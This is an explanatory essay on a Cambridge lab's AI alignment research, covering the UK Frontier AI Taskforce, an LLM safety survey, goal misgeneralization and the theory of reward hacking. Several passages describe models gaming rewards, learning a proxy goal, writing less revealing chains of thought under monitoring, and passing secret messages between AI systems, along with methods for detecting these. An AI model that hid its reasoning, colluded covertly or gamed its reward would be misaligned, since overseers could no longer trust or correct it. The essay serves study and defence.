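The group also worked with researchers outside alignment. Langosco, Krasheninnikov and Krueger wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) with Adrian Weller, Umang Bhatt and others. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, lists it among the key publications in its profile *David Krueger*. The paper identifies four characteristics that tend to make a system more of an agent: people leave more of the method unspecified, the system acts on the world more directly, it behaves more as if it had a goal, and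 it plans further ahead. All four are matters of degree, so the argument applies to present systems as well as imagined ones.

### A few months in government

In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger* profile, Krueger called the problem an "unprecedented global coordination challenge" in which technical research was unlikely to be decisive.

The British government was then hiring researchers for its Frontier AI Taskforce, a new team for testing the most advanced AI models. The taskforce's *first progress report* (2023), published that September, named Yarin Gal as research director. Gal had developed the dropout method as a student at Cambridge. The report described a looser role for Krueger, who was helping to plan the research programme before an international summit in November. By the summit, Krueger was also a research director.

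The Taskforce mainly argued that AI companies should not be the only ones to test their own models. Krueger worked on methods for testing models and openly acknowledged that these methods were immature. In the Cambridge interview, Krueger warned that a new way of prompting a model might bring out dangerous abilities that earlier tests had missed, and that it may be impossible to predict how a model will behave once people retrain it or connect it to other tools.

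The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in November 2023. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, announced in the *third progress report* (2024) that Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy after six months of helping to set it up.

### Eighteen problems and two hundred questions

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024), the group's broadest publication, lists 18 unsolved challenges and more than 200 research questions, each roughly the size of a PhD thesis. Six of its 42 authors gave Cambridge as their affiliation: Anwar (the first author), Krueger (the last), Langosco, Samuel Albanie, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Giulio Corsi. The survey came out in April 2024, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in September, the month Krueger left.

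Anwar and colleagues define their terms narrowly. A system is *aligned* if it is "trying" to behave as its developer intends, even if it fails through lack of ability. It is *safe* to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm, which depends on both how it works and how people use it. *Assurance* is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. A triage scheduler whose developer wanted short waits above all else would be aligned in this sense and still dangerous to stroke patients. Anwar and colleagues accept this, and note that a developer could use alignment to make a system more dangerous.

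| Category | Challenges, in plain words |
|---|---|
| Scientific understanding (7) | How models learn from examples in a prompt; what they can do; how ability changes with size; how they reason; risks from models that act as agents; risks from many agents together; trade-offs between safety and performance |
| Development and deployment (6) | Initial training produces misaligned models; further training does not reliably fix them; tests are biased; explanations are missing or unfaithful; users and hidden instructions can defeat safeguards; attackers can corrupt training data |
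| Society (5) | Whose values to build in; misuse; untrustworthy systems; economic disruption; weak governance |

The survey called a challenge foundational if safety would be very hard to assure without overcoming it, and it gave priority to problems that were "unambiguous (i.e. not speculative)". The second criterion makes sense in a document meant mainly to help newcomers choose a project, though it is odd for a group that specialised in speculative failures. By 2024 language models had also made several of those failures easy to study. For example, researchers could find a model that misled its users without having to build a maze.

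Researchers have made progress on several of the challenges since 2025, partly through Anwar's own work. Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A person or a second program can monitor the model by reading this text. The survey warned that the text may be misleading, because a model can reach its answer one way and write down another. Anwar lists a 2026 paper, written with Tim Baker and colleagues, that distinguishes two ways this monitoring can fail. In an *information gap*, the monitor cannot interpret the model's reasoning. In an *elicitation error*, the monitor misjudges whether the output has the property it is checking for. Training a model to satisfy a monitor can also teach it to write less revealing text, and the paper proposes a training objective based on mutual information to prevent this.

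Another 2026 paper, by Anwar, Julianna Piskorz and colleagues, is about detecting secret messages between AI systems, which relates to the survey's warning that groups of agents might collude. Its method measures how much more a message helps its intended recipient than it helps an outside monitor, whereas earlier methods inspected messages for anything odd. If a message raises the recipient's success at a task from 50% to 90%, but the monitor's only from 50% to 55%, the recipient has gained 35 points more, which suggests that the message contains something the monitor cannot read. A recipient might also gain more because it is better at the task, so a fair comparison needs a monitor of similar ability.

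Research on learning from examples in a prompt has also progressed, although on small problems. Anwar and four colleagues studied models trained to fit straight-line relationships from examples, and found that an attacker could easily hijack their predictions. Training on such attacks made the models much more robust. Attacks that worked on one large model often failed on another trained the same way, so the two had apparently learned different procedures. An explanation of one model's procedure may therefore not apply to other models.

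Testing has changed more than any of these. In 2023 developers did most of it themselves. The AI Security Institute has since tested more than 30 advanced models, according to its *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its tests also show that misuse has become a bigger problem, which independent testing can measure but does not by itself reduce. Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities* reports that success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025.

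### Montreal, and the students who stayed

Krueger moved to the University of Montreal and Mila in September 2024. In 2025 Krueger received a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a research appointment under Canada's national AI strategy, and founded Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns publicly on AI risk. Krueger took leave from the Montreal job for 2026.

Krueger's move did not end the students' degrees. Krasheninnikov lists both Krueger and Turner, who is in Cambridge, as supervisors. Turner works mainly on probabilistic machine learning and weather forecasting, but co-wrote their 2025 paper on how a language model's internal activity reflects the order in which it learned things. Krasheninnikov was also the last-named author of a 2025 paper on detecting high-stakes conversations from a model's internal activity. Anwar, a final-year student in CBL in 2026, lists only Krueger. Much of the alignment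 research still coming out of the lab therefore depended on two students whose shared supervisor was now in another country.

### Alignment in the department now

CBL advertised its permanent machine learning post in July 2025, seeking someone to work on machine learning, decision making or deep learning. The university's advertisement mentions neither alignment nor safety. The department planned to choose someone on 4 and 5 November 2025, but it is unclear who got the job. Miri Zilka's assistant professorship began three months later, but it is in Responsible Machine Learning, so it may well be a separate post. Either way, Zilka is interested in decisions such as those made in criminal justice, which is quite different from Krueger's interest.

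The clearest new commitment to alignment is a single PhD place. The University of Cambridge's *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety* (2026) offered full funding to a British or overseas student starting in October 2026 or January 2027. The university advertised it without naming a supervisor. The funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and was one of the funders of Krueger's group.

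The student will spend the first year and a half on one of two projects, both about whether a chain of thought can be trusted. In the first project, the student has another program paraphrase a model's chain of thought partway through, then checks whether the final answers get worse. Suppose the model solves 90 problems out of 100 with its original chain of thought and 70 with the paraphrase. The drop might mean that the original wording carried a hidden code, since rewording should make little difference if the model used words in their ordinary sense. It might also mean that the paraphrase lost a detail. Giving both versions to a different solver would help tell these apart, since a lost detail should hurt that solver as well. No drop would also be ambiguous, because a model that ignores its chain of thought would pass too.

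In the second project, a person, or a model imitating one, reads a model's chain of thought and predicts its answer. The model being tested could make this trivial by writing its answer at the end of the chain of thought, so the reader also has to predict what it would answer if the question were different. Suppose a triage model writes that it marked a patient urgent because of chest pain. The reader predicts that it would not mark the same patient urgent without chest pain. If the model still answers "urgent", its chain of thought left out something that affected its answer.

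The reader's accuracy can then serve as a reward in training. This reward is another proxy, and a model could learn to be predictable only on the kinds of changed question used in training. A fair test would need kinds of change that training did not include.

Other Cambridge students work on the same problem outside the department's programme. According to the ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows*, Puria Radmard, a PhD student in computational neuroscience, co-leads a team on chain-of-thought faithfulness at Meridian, a separate organisation, and the AI Security Institute funds part of the work.

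The new studentship gives its funder more influence than Krueger's donors had. In 2021 Gleave argued for leaving the start-up grant unrestricted, partly because Krueger was well placed to choose good students and needed to make them offers quickly. Under the 2026 terms, after the first project, the student, the supervisor and Coefficient Giving will decide together what to investigate next.

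## Goal misgeneralization: skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Suppose our hospital drops the waiting-time reward and instead rewards its scheduler for patients' recovery, the outcome it wanted all along. During training, every urgent patient arrives by ambulance and everyone else walks in. "See urgent patients first" and "see ambulance arrivals first" earn the same reward, so the scheduler may learn either. If it learned the ambulance rule, it will still manage the queue efficiently, but a stroke patient who comes in a relative's car will wait behind everyone who came by ambulance. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

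*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in agents built from neural networks. The project started at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people new to the field. Two of the six authors, Lauro Langosco and David Krueger, were at Cambridge. Krueger joined after the first preprint and proposed the formal definition of goal misgeneralization.

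### Agents and devices

Under that definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in an environment unlike the training one, it gets low reward and its behaviour looks more like the pursuit of some reward than like the output of an unoptimized mechanism, which Langosco and colleagues call a *device*. They call the training reward, $R$, the intended objective, and the reward that the policy appears to pursue, $R'$, its behavioural objective.

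To compare the two explanations, write $\tau$ for a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions that an observer sees. The probability of $\tau$ under each explanation is an average over many possible agents or many possible devices:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

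Here $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would produce the trajectory $\tau$, and $p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)$ is the probability that a device $d$ would. The $\eta$ terms are priors over rewards and devices. The policy counts as goal-directed if $p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each candidate goal $R$ is then proportional to $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$.

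Suppose a simulated mouse can move in four directions at each step, and it takes the only direct route to the top right corner of a maze, which is ten moves long. If the only device we consider moves at random, it would produce this path with probability $(1/4)^{10}$, about one in a million. Now consider 100 equally plausible agents, each heading straight for a different square. One of them is heading for the corner, so the agent explanation gives the path a probability of at least 1 in 100, about 10,000 times higher. If the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse's behaviour is an example of goal misgeneralization.

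Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills, since otherwise the agent memorises moves that stop working elsewhere. There must also be a proxy that correlates with the intended reward during training but not afterwards. Most realistic tasks probably meet both conditions, but the failure isn't inevitable, because it depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect the network to learn the proxy when it is simpler than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback. They compare this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about things like food and love.

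### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

The main experiments used Procgen, a set of simple video games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

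They then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some training levels. Randomizing its position in only 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

Agents sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins collected is a poor guide to an agent's goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that only ran and jumped to the right. They attributed the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, and showed the agent jumping against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

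Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going.

This also showed that two parts of the agent had learned different things. The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow and guides the actor's training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimates peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through it. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, so checking the critic alone would have led to a wrong prediction of the agent's behaviour.

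Langosco and colleagues also trained the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, instead of always in the corner. The agent still used the corner as a proxy for the cheese unless that region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always worked in training.

Another maze tested visual features. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time ($n = 102$, leaving out cases where the line blocked the way to the gem).

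In the last game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the key icons in the inventory display. Collecting keys was a step towards the intended goal of opening chests, but the agent had come to pursue this proxy for its own sake.

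Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid, where the sums are small enough to compute. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so the explanation with the lower number fits better.

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal where it was in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
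| Wanders after starting somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula classifies all four paths correctly, but the researchers generated them by rule to be clear examples of each type. They acknowledge that the calculation is impractical in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to choose. For the video games, they judged the agent by watching it and running follow-up tests like the permeable wall.

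### Incompetence, bad rewards and spurious correlations

An example from DeepMind shows how goal misgeneralization differs from incompetence. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to follow an expert bot. The agent got stuck when the researchers flipped its view upside down. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles as it followed the bot, but it collected repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

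Greater skill can therefore make things worse. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarded. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome.

In reward hacking, the agent does well on a score that is wrong, as the ankles-first scheduler did. The ambulance-first scheduler shows goal misgeneralization, because its score is correct and it would do badly on it as soon as urgent patients walked in. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Shah and colleagues could not tell which explained the behavior of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. The model may have learned to be informative from harmless questions, where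 that was the right thing to do. Or raters may have rewarded such answers directly, since OpenAI had told them to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training.

Goal misgeneralization is most similar to spurious correlation in supervised learning, and the root cause is much the same. An image classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them, for example, relies on a cue that was reliable only in training. Langosco and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning allows a cleaner separation between skill, which is roughly an understanding of how the environment works, and the goal, which is an understanding of what is rewarded. The main practical difference is that an agent can take a long series of competent steps towards a bad outcome, while a classifier just gives a wrong label.

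Shah and colleagues also require that the model be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, or at least learn to do so quickly. Langosco and colleagues don't require this, and the difference matters for the yellow gem.

### When several goals fit

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that shrinking the picture to the agent's resolution made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Choosing the gem doesn't show a preference for it if the agent can't see the line. They built a simpler maze without this flaw and trained over 1,000 agents, most of which still chose the yellow gem over a red line.

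Agents trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem, although their training differed only in the random seed. The explanation seems to be that a screen makes yellow by combining red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and training doesn't favour any of these. "Find something bright in the green channel" describes some of these agents better than "find yellow things" or "find lines". This explanation accounts for only about half of the variation between agents.

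In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 squares. In about 5,000 test mazes, the network had to choose between the cheese and the top right corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues could predict its choice 82.4% of the time from three distances, including the distance between the cheese and the fork in the route. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close by.

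The 2022 definition does not handle this well. It doesn't specify how low the reward has to be, and its most probable goal switches between cheese and corner from maze to maze. A single reward such as "cheese if it is near, otherwise the corner" would fit the behaviour better, but with enough such conditions, any behaviour will fit some reward. Only a prior over rewards can exclude these tailored goals, and the definition doesn't specify one.

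### Does the observer supply the goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and we can always specify the goal more finely than the evidence can distinguish. On their view, a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a chosen formal model fits the system.

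Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a network learns a collection of habits triggered by different contexts, rather than a true underlying goal. People may find it convenient to summarise these habits as a goal. Philosophers have asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Belrose and Pope think there is no precise answer, because evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

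The definitions can hold despite much of this. Langosco and colleagues require only that a policy *appears* to optimise another reward, and Shah and colleagues state that no internal goal is needed. A description like "moves right" also has predictive value, since it correctly predicted what would happen at the permeable wall and "moves to the wall" did not.

Mini and colleagues went further by intervening inside the network. They found that 11 of the 128 channels at a layer about halfway through it track where the cheese is. Replacing the activity in those channels with activity from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, by raising it, was often enough to send the mouse to a chosen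 spot with no cheese in it, though some spots were hard to steer it to. The dependence on the cheese's position is therefore a real property of the network rather than an observer's interpretation. This does not settle whether the network "wants" cheese, and it fits Belrose and Pope's picture of context-dependent habits quite well.

I think the critics are right about fine-grained goals but would be wrong to conclude that the failure isn't real. The stroke patient still waits, however we describe the scheduler. Belrose and Pope's frog is safe only while black dots are usually flies, and goal misgeneralization is about what happens when that changes.

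### Training on the cases that matter

Randomizing 2% of levels fixed the agent's behavior in CoinRun, so varied training data may be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues found that it also worked in their own tests on CoinRun and in a game they designed, where an agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone. Training on longer episodes corrected this. These results are encouraging because an agent could in principle have learned a strange rule that worked only on the randomized levels.

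It is hard to know what to vary. The hospital would have to realise that ambulances matter before it could add urgent patients who walk in to the training data. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic, and nobody can list them all.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, whose co-authors include Krueger and Usman Anwar, propose letting an adversary look for the important cases. A policy's *regret* on a level $\theta$ is how far it falls short of the best possible policy there:

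$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$. The adversary chooses the mix of levels where regret is highest, and training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest against that adversary. A level is *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy perfectly can cost true reward.

If the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 mazes and finding it is worth 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. Ordinary training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could produce this mouse, even though it would rarely find the cheese if the cheese were usually elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can fail this way whenever the share of levels where the two goals differ (here, mazes where going to the corner doesn't find the cheese) is no larger than the shortfall that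 training tolerates.

An adversary would instead give the mouse only the other ten mazes, where its regret is 1. A policy that solves every maze has zero regret whichever mazes the adversary chooses. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of that therefore has regret of at most 0.01 on any maze or mixture of mazes. By this reasoning, the paper's second theorem guarantees that approximate minimax-regret training avoids goal misgeneralization under any shift within the same set of levels. Using regret instead of low reward also keeps the adversary from choosing impossible mazes, where every policy scores nothing and so has no regret.

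Real adversaries are less reliable. One stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and replays them, and a more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small edits to them. When distinguishing levels made up 1% of the training distribution, ordinary training still produced a mouse that went to the corner, while all the adversarial methods produced mice that went for the cheese. Ordinary training needed about 10% to avoid the corner-seeking behavior. In a second maze, where a dish served as the proxy, ordinary training already worked at 1%.

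In keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The methods have to estimate the best achievable reward on each level, and in practice they use the highest score the agent has ever had on that level. Agents rarely score well by chance when chests are scarce, so this estimate was too low. When the researchers calculated the best score exactly, ACCEL worked in all three environments, even when only 0.001% of levels were distinguishing levels. That calculation is easy for a small maze but can't be done for most real tasks.

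The adversary can work even if nobody has identified the proxy, which is an advantage over adding variety by hand. But it must be able to create or find levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and the reward must be correct on those levels. The hospital's simulator would need to be able to produce a stroke patient who walks in.

Armstrong and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no reward in the new environment. Their agent looked at unlabelled levels with the coin in new places and formed two hypotheses about what had earned reward. After a person picked the right one, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without that help, it pursued both goals and got the coin in 65.42%. The method is proprietary and was tested only in this environment. It resembles deferring to a person when models disagree, except that here the disagreement is about the goal.

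### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from small games that researchers built to produce the failure. Shah and colleagues also found a simple case in Gopher, a large DeepMind language model. They showed it ten examples in which the model asks the user for two unknown values and then works out a sum. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before answering.

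More recent experiments use reinforcement learning, as developers do. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained small models on multiple-choice maths problems where the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was accurate, but solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. When they then shuffled the options, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, while the same model trained on shuffled answers got 67% right. Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights largely avoided this failure.

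Some models worked out the right number but still chose A. Another AI judged that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did this in 66% of its answers, but a stricter check of the final number put the figure at 19%. A further 200 steps of training on shuffled answers helped unevenly, and in two training runs the 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose A on about 84% of questions about other subjects.

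Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. The models that calculated correctly kept the relevant skill, which fits Shah and colleagues' account. But always choosing A takes no skill, and a very simple device could do it, so it would probably not count as goal-directed under Langosco and colleagues' comparison.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, a team that includes two Cambridge researchers, separated skill from behaviour more clearly in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They taught a small model two personas. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused the same questions when they were labelled B, while "Bob" did the opposite. At first the model used each persona about half the time. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then made it answer as Alice every time. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40%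 to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

The model still had the skill, and training had only changed which persona it used. Barzdukas and colleagues call the set-up artificial, and they had put the refusals in themselves, so the experiment shows what training can select but not how often such personas arise naturally. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that variety in training is enough. In a version with six labels, training on any three left the model refusing tasks with the other three. In another version, the labels were years, and training on tasks from 2025 left the model underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks fixed performance for that year but did not change it for 2027.

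## Reward hacking and learned rewards

*Reward hacking* means raising a proxy reward while the true reward falls. The hospital's first scheduler did this when it cut waiting times by putting the ankle patients ahead of the stroke patient. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition and proved that almost no useful proxy can rule it out. Two of its four authors, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and David Krueger, were at Cambridge.

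### Hackable and unhackable proxies

The theory starts from how often a policy does each thing. A policy's *visit count* for an action $a$ in a situation $s$ is the expected number of times it takes that action there, with later times counting for less:

$$\mathcal{F}^\pi(s,a) = E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\Big]$$

The expected total reward, or *return*, is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action:

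$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\mathcal{F}^\pi(s,a)$$

Without the discount $\gamma$, a policy that takes a 3-point action twice and a 1-point action four times has a return of $3 \times 2 + 1 \times 4 = 10$. The return is linear in the visit counts, which are the number of times the policy takes each action. We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as a direction. Policies further along that direction have higher returns.

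Two reward functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are *unhackable* if no change in policy that raises the proxy return can lower the true return, whatever route training takes. Skalse and colleagues wanted a condition this strong because reinforcement learning is unpredictable, and performance on the true reward sometimes collapses suddenly after improving for a long time.

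Some unhackable proxies are of no interest. An *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, so finding one is as hard as finding the true reward. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same score, so training has nothing to improve. A designer would like a *simplification*, which gives the same score to some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but never reverses a ranking or separates policies that tie under the true reward.

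Suppose a robot picks a fixed set of rooms to clean from a large room, worth 3 to the owner, and two small rooms, worth 1 each. The proxy reward counts only the large room. The four sets that include the large room are worth 3, 4, 4 and 5 to the owner, and each has a proxy reward of 3. The other four are worth 0, 1, 1 and 2, and each has a proxy reward of 0. Any set with a higher proxy reward than another is also worth more to the owner, so this proxy is an unhackable simplification.

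The robot can also act partly by chance. Cleaning the two small rooms has a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 0. Cleaning only the large room, one time in five, has a return of 0.6 on both. Switching from the small rooms to the occasional large one therefore raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. The same happens for any chance of cleaning the large room between zero and two thirds.

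### Why chance rules out nearly every proxy

The example reflects a general result. Skalse and colleagues proved that if two reward functions are unhackable over all policies, including those that can choose actions at random, then one of them is trivial or the two are equivalent. They assumed a finite number of states and actions, but nothing about how the environment works.

The three-room example illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the robot cleans each room with probability 0.5. If it raises the probability for the large room by 0.1 and lowers the probability for each small room by 0.2, the proxy return rises by 0.3 and the true return falls by 0.1. This is possible because the two rewards value the rooms in different proportions and the robot can raise or lower every probability.

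The general proof has three steps:

1. Take two policies that tie on the first reward. Shrink the differences between them until both fit inside a small region of visit-count space where every direction is available. This preserves the tie, because returns are linear.
2. Inside that region, each reward has a flat surface of policies that tie with a given one. If the two surfaces were different, some nearby policy would be better on one reward and worse on the other, which would make the pair hackable. The surfaces must therefore be the same.
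3. The two policies then tie on the second reward as well, and linearity carries this back to the original pair. If every tie on one reward is a tie on the other, and no ranking is reversed, the rankings are identical.

It is hard to show that such a region exists, because mixing two policies' action probabilities doesn't necessarily mix their visit counts in the same way. For example, a robot in a corridor that flips a coin once and keeps going left or right behaves very differently from one that flips at every step. Skalse and colleagues show that the visit counts of policies that give every action some positive probability still fill a full-dimensional region.

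Considering only good policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not rule out reward hacking. In the three-room example, a robot that always cleans the small rooms and cleans the large one 99% of the time has a proxy return of 2.97 and a true return of 4.97. If it stops cleaning the small rooms and always cleans the large one, the proxy return rises to 3 and the true return falls to 3.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and that developers should check the resulting policy before using it. They also argue that a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is a proxy for everything else that people care about, so it is hackable with respect to those broader values.

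Both conclusions depend on a very strict definition. A pair of policies counts even if the loss in true reward is tiny or training would never reach them. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts cases where the true reward rises as the proxy falls, such as a dishwashing robot that could have solved climate change while leaving the plates dirty. The paper itself states that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. The theorem rules out one kind of safety guarantee but doesn't estimate how often a proxy will fail.

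### Finite choices, and a correction

The result is more encouraging if the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the eight fixed sets of rooms. Skalse and colleagues stated that for any true reward and any finite list containing at least two policies with different visit counts, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

We can find one by gradually turning the true reward into its opposite. Every ranking must eventually reverse, and each passes through a tie first. At the first new tie, no ranking has reversed, so the reward is unhackable. It is no longer equivalent to the true reward because it ties policies whose true rewards differ. In the three-room example, we can lower the reward for each small room from 1. The ranking stays the same until that reward reaches 0, which gives the example's proxy. At −0.1, the proxy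 would rank an idle robot above one that cleans a small room.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, showed that this theorem needs an added condition, that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. The simplest exception is a list of two policies. A proxy must either rank them in the true order, which makes it equivalent, rank them in the opposite order, which makes it hackable, or rank them as equal, which makes it trivial. The same is true of longer lists whose visit counts lie on one line, because all the differences in return shrink to zero together. The original proof works once the condition is added. A corollary in the 2022 paper, that a non-trivial simplification exists whenever no two policies tie, also fails for a list of two.

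Even the corrected theorem has limited practical use. It shows that a suitable proxy exists, but its method for finding one requires knowing the true reward. It also applies better to a hospital choosing among five finished schedulers than to training, when most systems adjust probabilities continuously.

The 2026 paper extends this work to errors in a *world model*, an agent's predictions of what its actions will lead to. For example, a hospital might train a scheduler in a simulated emergency department with the right reward but slightly wrong predictions of how long treatment takes. The paper calls two world models *exploitable* if some policy scores higher than another under one model and lower under the other.

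The 2022 proof does not apply to world models, because returns are not linear in a model's probabilities. The new proof uses the direction in which a small change of policy raises the return fastest. If that direction differs between two models for any policy, some small change improves the return under one model and worsens it under the other. If it is the same for every policy, the two models rank all policies identically. Every pair of models that isn't trivial or equivalent is therefore exploitable when all policies are available, and the theorem about reward hacking follows as a special case.

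The guarantee for finite lists does not hold here, but its absence does not always make exploitation possible. In the paper's counterexample, every possible world model ranks the three policies in the same order. This rules out exploitation, but it also means that no safe model with a different ranking exists.

More usefully, the paper calculates how far ahead an agent can safely plan if people tolerate small mistakes. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let $\delta$ be the largest amount by which the two models' probabilities for the next situation can differ. The models cannot disagree about two policies by more than $\varepsilon$ in both directions if the planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

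$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and an error of one percentage point, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model a hundred times more accurate.

### A definition based on ordinary behaviour

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object that almost every proxy is hackable under the 2022 definition, so it cannot separate a sensible proxy from an absurd one. If a designer rewards the exact opposite of what they want, the result will be bad, but few people would call it reward hacking.

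Their definition starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving or a chatbot before reinforcement learning. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journey times under normal driving. Self-driving cars trained on it blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

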